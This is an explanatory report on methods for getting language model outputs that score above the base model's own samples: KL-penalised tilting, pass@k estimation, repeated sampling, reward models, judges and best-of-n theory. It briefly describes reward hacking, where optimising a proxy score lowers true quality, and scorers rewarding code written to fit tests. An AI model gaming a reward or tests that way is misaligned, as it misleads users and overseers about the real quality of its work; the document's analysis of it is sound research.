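# Getting outputs that score higher than a language model's own samples

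## What a model's samples are and what it means to beat them

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response. Someone who types a question into a chatbot normally gets one response, drawn at random according to those probabilities. A second try gives a different response, which may be better or worse.

Researchers have found many ways to do better than that single draw. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Other methods steer a response while the model is still writing it, train the model further on responses that scored well, or concentrate its probability on responses that were already likely. All of them start from a base model, the model whose outputs someone wants to improve. Many papers call it the reference policy. It can come straight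 from pretraining, or it can be a chat model that has already gone through several rounds of training and serves as the base for the next one.

### How a response gets its probability

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as the product of the steps:

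p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a response has three tokens and the network gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, the response's probability is their product, 0.27. Generation stops when the model produces a special end token. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) spells out this convention, which makes the product the probability of the complete response rather than the probability that a response starts with those tokens.

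The sampler's settings also shape the distribution. For instance, a low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely at every step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, therefore take the base distribution to be the distribution of outputs under a given temperature, stopping rule and length limit. In the rest of this report, the same network run with different settings counts as a different base model.

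Any particular long response is extremely improbable. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured a small reasoning model whose answers to mathematics questions averaged 10,422 tokens. The entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of how uncertain each step is, averaged 0.44 nats, about the same as a coin weighted 84 to 16. (A nat is the unit of entropy used with natural logarithms.) Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of one in 10 to the power 2,000 for the probability of a typical response. In practice, the total probability of all the good responses is what matters. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of quantity coverage.

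### Rewards, scorers and distance

A reward is a number that measures how good a response to a given prompt is. It can take a range of values, or just 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Methods usually aim to raise the average reward of the responses they return.

The scorer is whatever assigns an output its score. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both common kinds in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and accepted equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. Open-ended requests had no reference answer, so they used a reward model, which predicts how good a response is and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

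True reward is the quality the user cares about, and proxy reward is the score that stands in for it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. In its traffic control example, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. The definition doesn't require that correlation to hold when people drive differently. Optimising a proxy strongly can break the correlation and leave the true reward lower than the base policy's, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

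KL divergence measures how far a method has moved the distribution of responses. Write p for the base model's distribution and q for the method's. For each response, take the logarithm of q(y)/p(y), then average over responses drawn from q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a method always returns the same response, and the base model gives that response probability 0.15, the divergence is log(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats. The usual reason for wanting a small divergence is that a method that stays close to the base model largely preserves the model's other abilities (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). But Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found large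 differences in response length between trained models that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable. In the online form, the model being trained generates responses, a scorer grades them, and the updated model generates the next batch. In the offline form, the model trains on a fixed set of responses that were generated and scored beforehand. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) points out that offline training lets a team generate a dataset once and reuse it to compare many training configurations, at the risk that the model drifts away from the one that produced the data.

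Training can also fall between fully offline and fully online, depending on how many weight updates pass before the generating model is refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this number, using a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Their starting model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 47.4% of the problems in the Math500 test set. Fully offline training raised this to 53.7%. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates gave 58.9%, and refreshing it after every update did no better. The result covers one model and one family of tasks, but it suggests that online training can keep most of its benefit even when the data comes from a model that is many updates out of date.

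### The target that most methods share

Maximising average reward, the obvious goal, means putting all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This happens even with a perfect reward. If the reward is imperfect, the top response may well score highest only because of a flaw in the scorer.

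The standard remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The objective becomes

J(q) = (average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β is a positive number that sets the price, in units of reward, of moving one nat. Beirami and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, several methods of steered generation and fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs as attempts at this same problem.

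It has an exact solution, and the proof is short. The version here follows *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Write r(y) for the reward of response y. Both terms of the objective are averages under q, so they combine:

J(q) = Σ q(y) [ r(y) − β log( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), which allows it to move inside the logarithm:

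J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This looks almost like a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the quantities p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting t into the objective leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ t)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals t. So t is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z. This requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever the rewards have an upper limit.

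The tilted distribution t is the base model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then renormalised. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that it appears in statistical physics as the Boltzmann distribution and in control theory in the 2000s, and that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

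Korbak and colleagues read the formula for t as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from choosing how to reach it. One can train a new model to approximate t, or keep the same model and sample from it differently. Neither method is exact in general. Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model, and there may be no network weights that reproduce t perfectly.

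### Four responses, worked through

For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The base model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. A single sample from the base model then has an average reward of 0.39. The best response, C, comes up about once in seven samples.

We assume for now that the scorer's output equals the true reward. For β = 0.25, the factors exp(r/β) are 2.23 for A, 7.39 for B, 36.6 for C and 1.49 for D. Multiplying each by its base probability gives 1.113, 2.217, 5.490 and 0.075, which sum to Z = 8.894. Dividing by Z gives the row for β = 0.25 in the table. The other rows repeat the calculation for other values of β.

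| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (base model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.390 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.323 | 0.241 | 0.036 | 0.462 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 0.617 | 0.008 | 0.706 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.962 | 0.0001 | 0.884 | 1.70 |
| close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 1.90 |

When β is very large, the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps the optimum there. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to C. Going from β = 0.1 to that limit moves the distribution another 0.2 nats from the base model but raises the reward by only 0.016. At β = 0.25, a method that always returned C would score 0.9 − 0.25 × 1.90, or about 0.43, on the full objective, while the tilted distribution scores 0.55.

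A response can have a reward above the base model's average and still lose probability, because it gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. At β = 0.25, this threshold is 0.546. Response B's reward of 0.5 is above average but below the threshold, so its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.249.

Tilting does not always narrow the distribution. Wu and colleagues give a two-response example in which the correct response starts at probability 0.1 and the tilt multiplies its odds by nine. The two responses become equally likely, so the tilted distribution is more varied than the base model's.

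Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β, so a value of β from one paper is of little use with another paper's scorer. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also put 1/β where the formula above has β, so a large β in their papers gives the reward more influence. Some teams drop the penalty by setting β = 0, and Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, cite several recent training recipes that did this and improved performance. They associate dropping the penalty with tasks where a program can check the answer, and keeping it with tasks where reward hacking is a danger. In practice, training with β = 0 does not reach the bottom row of the table, because it stops long before the model collapses onto one response.

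### Two senses of going beyond the model

Suppose we add a fifth response, E, with a reward of 1.0, higher than all the others. If the base model gives E probability zero, the tilted distribution also gives it zero, because zero times any finite factor is zero. Lowering β does not change this. The objective also rules out E, because any distribution that gives E positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the base model.

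Real models rarely give a response zero probability. Wu and colleagues note that a softmax over finite logits gives every token some probability, so every finite response that the generation rules allow has some too. Exact zeros come from those rules, such as when a sampler keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. But a tiny probability is not much better than zero. If E has a base probability of one in a million, the tilt at β = 0.25 raises it to only about six in a million. E becomes likelier than C only when β is below about 0.0084, where even a small error in the scorer could change which response is likelier.

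"Beyond the model's own distribution" can mean two things. A method can make good responses more likely, as the tilt does for C, or it can produce responses that the model would practically never have given, as it would have to do for E. Most methods in use do the first.

Making a model's rare successes dependable can help a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on hard graph-colouring puzzles. The trained model was right 96% of the time in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. But when the reward is only 1 or 0, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so unusual solutions don't become more likely relative to common ones.

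The second is harder to achieve and to recognise. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compares a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a version that adds a bonus for exploration. The standard algorithm shifted the model towards responses that were already likely under the base model, while the bonus led to less likely ones. The responses must also be good, since nonsense is improbable too. Researchers still dispute how often reinforcement learning achieves this; *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls the two camps "sharpening" and "discovery".

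The line between the two senses depends on how many samples one can draw. A response with probability one in ten thousand is very unlikely to appear in ten samples but almost certain to appear in a hundred thousand.

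## Measuring what the model can already produce, and choosing a scorer

Two measurements are useful before choosing a method. The first is headroom, which is how much better the results would be if someone could always pick the best of several responses from the base model. The second is how often the available scorer picks that response, because a model may produce many good responses that a weak scorer misses.

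### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with probability 0.01 therefore appears at least once in 100 draws 63% of the time. It takes 459 draws to be 99% sure of seeing it. In general, 99% certainty takes about 4.6/p draws, so an answer ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

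Nobody knows p in advance. One could draw k samples per problem and note whether any of them passed, but the result is noisy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) draws a larger number n, counts the c correct samples and computes

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. Each subset is as good as a fresh batch of k draws, so averaging over all of them gives an unbiased estimate with less noise. With 3 correct in 100 samples, pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.27. Putting 3/100 into the first formula instead gives 0.26, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. For large n the factorials overflow, so the code in *HLS-Eval* (2025) multiplies the terms 1 − k/i for i from n − c + 1 to n, which gives the same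 fraction.

A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that averaging p first and then applying the formula overstates this score whenever problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never. The average success rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts a pass@10 of 65%. The real pass@10 is 45%, and pass@k cannot exceed 50% for any k.

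Extrapolating pass@k to larger k is also risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem cannot by themselves determine pass@k for k above n, even with unlimited problems, so any forecast relies on an assumption about how many problems are very hard. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts pass@10,000 from dozens to hundreds of samples. It gives each extra sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, which is sensible because the problems solved least often determine the curve at large k.

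Pass@k means little when guessing works. On four-option multiple-choice questions, random guesses reach a pass@16 of 99%.

### How far repeated sampling goes

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k on five tasks. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and formal proofs (MiniF2F). For the fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, where the model must fix real issues in software projects, they made 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. All attempts at a problem were independent and used the same prompt and settings.

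Pass@k rose steadily on every task. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Among smaller models, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. But no Pythia model of any size solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries.

Many of the curves fitted the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative numbers estimated from the data, but some did not, such as the smaller Llama model's curve on formal proofs. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison assumes that tests are available to identify the successful attempt.

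GSM8K and MATH have no such tests for a new question, so Brown and colleagues tried other ways of selecting answers. Majority voting extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. It needs no scorer, but it works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. With enough samples, it returns the model's most probable answer. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and every wrong answer has less than 0.1, voting over many samples is almost always right. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.4, voting almost always returns that answer, even though pass@k still approaches 1.

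This explains the widest gap in the study. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best of three selection methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods were majority voting, choosing the response with the highest reward model score, and voting weighted by those scores. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct GSM8K answers and found more than 90% of them sound, so a better scorer would usually have had sound reasoning to recognize.

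A trained selector can recover some of these minority answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares one with majority voting on 32 samples per prompt, counting only prompts with both right and wrong samples. On Countdown, a number puzzle, voting chose a wrong answer on 24.7% of prompts and the selector on 3.1%. When the correct samples were in the minority, the selector chose correctly 93% of the time on Countdown, but only 38% of the time on GSM8K. Countdown answers are arithmetic expressions, which are easy to check, and this may explain part of the difference.

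Newer measurements show that the curves can flatten. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 unpublished mathematics problems. Pass@k rose from 29% to 46%, but the gain shrank from 5.4 points for the first doubling of k to 1.5 for the last. GPT-5 then failed all 100 further attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems. This rules out only frequent successes, because a model that solves a problem 3% of the time would still fail 100 attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

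Switching to a different system helped more than rerunning the same one. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved one problem that no other run in Epoch AI's records had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 such problems. Together, all the systems solved 57% of the problems. On the benchmark's hardest tier, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a pass@10 of 38%, and models up to then had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once. Later models have solved nearly all of that tier, so a ceiling measured this way applies only to the models tested.

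For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, the headroom is often smaller but still useful. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line jobs. A single run succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five runs succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click in a screenshot. A perfect choice among eight samples beat the model's default answer by 5.1 to 11.0 points, but the correct location often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so a vote would have missed it.

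### What each kind of scorer can detect

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. It finds a valid proof whenever the samples contain one, so the success rate after selection equals pass@k. It also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so it cannot detect a mistranslated question. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that scorers that are accurate, take little compute and are hard to game exist only in domains with formal rules, where a proof checker, running a program or the rules of a game can determine whether an output succeeds.

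Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with those the test writer expected, so a program that passes may still fail on other inputs. Brown and colleagues found that the test suites for 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, in some cases because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

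Tests can also pass wrong programs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. Both correctness tests reset the random seed to zero, so they checked the same single matrix of each size. The speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but didn't check the answers. One program got full marks even though rounding errors made it return a wrong eigenvector for some two-by-two matrices whose entries had very different magnitudes. Such false positives limit what extra samples can achieve, as a later section explains.

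An outcome reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and returns one number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual ways to train one. With right-or-wrong labels, the model learns to predict the probability that a response is correct. With pairs of responses, training minimises

−log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

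where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt may mean something quite different on another. Such a model can rank responses to the same prompt, but its raw score is a poor basis for deciding whether the winner is good enough to use.

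A reward model normally runs no code and looks nothing up. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and language-model judges mostly by having them pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 77.6% on mathematics, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, averaged only 79.5% but scored 89.8% on mathematics. The average is therefore a poor guide to performance on a single subject. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection, but Liu and colleagues warn that benchmark scores may not match those results and that many reward models do worse on unfamiliar subjects and formats.

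Process reward models score each step of a response, given the problem and the steps before it. Some estimate whether the step is correct. Others estimate the prefix value, which is the chance that a solution continuing from that step will end up right. A correct but pointless step could get a high score from the first kind of model and a low score from the second.

A common test is ProcessBench, in which the scorer must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The main metric is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses harder material. It tests scorers on leading models' answers to recent Olympiad problems and counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong. A scorer needs to be tested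 on the task it will be used for, because finding a wrong step and recognising a right final answer are different skills, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

Steps are harder to judge when an agent is using tools. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 agent steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and asked 20 language models to do the same. The experts agreed with one another on 89.1% of steps. The best model matched the experts on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first harmful step, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The two models the study examined in most detail labelled too many steps as helpful.

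Language models can also judge whole responses, following written instructions on what to reward. These judges adapt easily to a new task, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists two known biases: judges favour their own outputs, and the order of the responses affects the verdict. Coarse scores can also produce ties. When Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, 26.7% of comparisons were tied.

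Their remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge puts 0.6 on a score of 5 and 0.4 on a score of 4, the response gets 4.6. On one pair of runs, the ordinary five-point judge tied 88 times in 100 and chose correctly the other 12 times, while the averaged score never tied and was right 69 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have made it right about 56 times, so the real gain is about 13 in 100. Over many pairs, averaging 16 judgments raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, but repetition removes only random noise. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a judge fooled by an answer once tends to be fooled by it again, and that other judges tend to be fooled by the same answer.

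The table compares selection by language models with a perfect choice from the same candidates.

| Benchmark and candidates | Baseline | After selection | At least one correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five runs of one model | 83.1% (single run) | 86.5% | 92.1% | Kwok and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, one run from each of three models | 76.1% (average run) | 78.2% | 84.4% | Kwok and colleagues |
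| GAIA, eight runs | 49.1% (majority vote) | 64.2% | 77.4% | Fan and colleagues |

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the last gap in each row, between selection and a perfect choice, the generation-verification gap. Selection captured a little over a third of the available gain on Terminal-Bench and a quarter on SWE-bench Verified. Running all three SWE-bench models and choosing between them scored only 1.4 points higher than always using the best one, which scored 76.8%. The figure for GAIA, whose questions need web research, comes from the best of 20 combinations of judge and selection rule. Three of the five judges did worse than majority voting when the rule was to take the first run that the judge predicted would succeed.

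Giving the judge tools can help. Sun and colleagues built a judge that lists what the task requires, runs checks in the agent's finished workspace and records the evidence. They tested it on 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with five runs each, and at least one run succeeded on 86 of them. The judge got credit for 80 tasks, against 74 for a judge that used the same model but only read the transcripts. However, a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first place was correct, which favours a method that sorts runs into a few verdicts over one that gives finely graded scores. The system also took roughly ten times as long when used while an agent was still working.

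### Auditing a scorer

Published results narrow the choice of scorer, but it still needs testing on the prompts and base model it will be used with. A reasonable test starts with a few hundred prompts that played no part in building the scorer. For each prompt, the tester draws as many responses as the method will compare, using the settings planned for real use, and then identifies the good ones by independent means, such as reference answers, more thorough tests or human experts. Using the judge that supplies the reward, or a closely related one, would make the test circular.

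The next step is to score every response and record how often the top-scored one is the best, or at least correct. That rate can be compared with three others from the same samples: the success rate of a random response, that of majority voting where answers can match, and pass@n. It also helps to report results separately for prompts that have both right and wrong responses, because the scorer makes no difference on the others. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, only 36 of the 89 tasks had both.

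One scored pool can show how the result changes with the number of responses. Sort the K responses to a prompt from lowest to highest score and write r_j for the true reward of the j-th. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the average reward from picking the top-scored of N responses drawn from the pool:

V(N) = Σ r_j × C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)

The fraction is the probability that response j is the highest-scored of the N. Take five responses with true rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, in ascending order of score. The scorer ranks the correct response above the wrong one in four of the six correct-wrong pairs, which is better than chance. But V(N) rises from 0.4 with one response to 0.5 with two, then falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0 with three, four and five, because the top-scored response is wrong. The formula applies only up to N = K, and a curve that is still rising there may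 fall later.

*Whether or Where?* applies this kind of check to 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using 32 responses per prompt. In six pairings, all on the same Python programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct ones than the whole pool. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which scorers would cause trouble almost as well as the top-end check did, so it is still worth computing. The top-end check also gives the number of responses at which the trouble begins.

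A judge that beats majority voting may be working out the answer itself instead of choosing well among the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, separates the two by giving credit only for choices among the candidates and by measuring how much each judge gains from seeing them. If most of the gain comes from solving, letting the judge answer directly may be simpler.

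Cost also matters when choosing a scorer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares GPT-4o with a much smaller judge by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct responses and on wrong ones. The two were close on the hardest problems, so the cheaper judge was better value there, but GPT-4o was clearly ahead on somewhat easier problems.

The last step is to read the wrong responses that scored highest, because they show what the scorer rewards by mistake, such as length, a confident tone or code written to fit the tests. Sun and colleagues examined the six mixed tasks their system got wrong. In two, it had accepted a failed run by relying on evidence the agent had left behind. In two, it had read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only correct run. In the other two, it could not run the decisive check. Each of these problems needs a different fix.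 Some apparent failures will turn out to be errors in the reference answers. For example, only one GSM8K problem was marked wrong in all 10,000 of the larger Llama model's attempts, and that problem's reference answer was incorrect.

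## Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n draws n independent responses with the same sampling settings and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. It works with any base model and any scorer that can judge a complete response. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and n is the only number to choose. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits Cobbe and colleagues with the standard form that uses a trained scorer. They generated many solutions to each mathematics problem and ranked them with a model trained to recognise correct ones.

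### The distribution of the winning response

Best-of-n turns the base model's distribution into a new one, and a short argument gives its formula. Take any response y. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n samples do, which has probability F(y)^n. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the winner has the same score as y:

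P(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Beirami and colleagues prove this for a finite set of responses that all have different scores, so P(y) is the probability of returning y itself. If several responses share a score, the formula gives their combined probability, and each response's share of it is proportional to its base probability. With a perfect right-or-wrong scorer, the chance of returning a correct response is pass@n.

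The table shows the four-response example from the first section with n = 4 and an accurate scorer, listing the responses from lowest to highest score.

| Response | True reward | Base probability | F⁻ | F | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0915 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.4305 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.4780 |

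The mean reward rises from 0.390 for a single sample to 0.664.

Only the order of the scores affects the last column. If C's score fell from 0.9 to 0.51, C would still rank first and every probability would stay the same. This suits reward models trained on pairs of responses, because their scores are hard to compare across prompts. However, the scorer has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice is random and the average quality is 0.74.

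### Win rate and distance from the base model

The win rate is how often the returned response beats a fresh sample from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. If ties never happen, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1). Its n samples and the fresh sample all come from the same model, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. The fresh sample therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins otherwise.

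The KL divergence takes one more step. Write u for the share of base-model samples that score below a given response. For a single sample from the base model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When every response has a tiny probability, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses:

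KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u over winners)

The average of log u for the largest of n such numbers is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, as is n/(n + 1) for the win rate. Their simplest example has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the true divergence from the base model approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the base model's samples are also good and tie.

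The effect is milder in the four-response example (n = 4), where the exact KL divergence is 0.554 nats, against a bound of 0.636, and the exact win rate is 77.1%, against a bound of 80%.

If all scores differ and no response has a base probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win-rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. Both errors are negligible for long responses with finely graded scores, but they matter for short factual answers. With the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the KL formula was clearly too high by the time n reached 20. The errors also matter for right-or-wrong scorers, however long the responses are. If 30% of the base model's responses are correct, the KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats.

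For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, the base model's probability of the response that won:

(1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log( [1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε )

Its average in the four-response example is 0.607, between the true divergence and the bound. They conjecture that the average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

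### How close this comes to the best possible

Some other method might win more often while staying just as close to the base model. Gui and colleagues showed in the BoNBoN paper that there is almost no room for this. Without ties, the win rate of any method is the average value of u over the responses it returns. Finding the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is therefore the problem from the first section with u in place of the reward. The solution is again a tilted distribution, proportional to p(y) exp(c·u(y)), where a larger c moves it further from the base model. Its win rate is

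1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

For each n, one can find the c that gives the same KL divergence as best-of-n and compare the two win rates.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is just under one percentage point.

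The theorem assumes that no two responses have the same score and that the base distribution is continuous, which is a fair approximation when no single response is likely. It also assumes that the same reward ranks the samples and decides which response wins. Beirami and colleagues dropped the continuity assumption in an example with only three possible responses and still found the two curves very close.

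The result holds for win rate but not for mean reward. In the four-response example, a tilted distribution 0.554 nats from the base model has a mean reward of 0.684, compared with 0.664 for best-of-4. The tilt uses the size of each reward, so it moves more probability to C, while best-of-4 also raises the probability of B because B outranks more than half of the samples. The gap is wider in an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), where three responses have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.24, and the tilted distribution at the same distance has 0.32.

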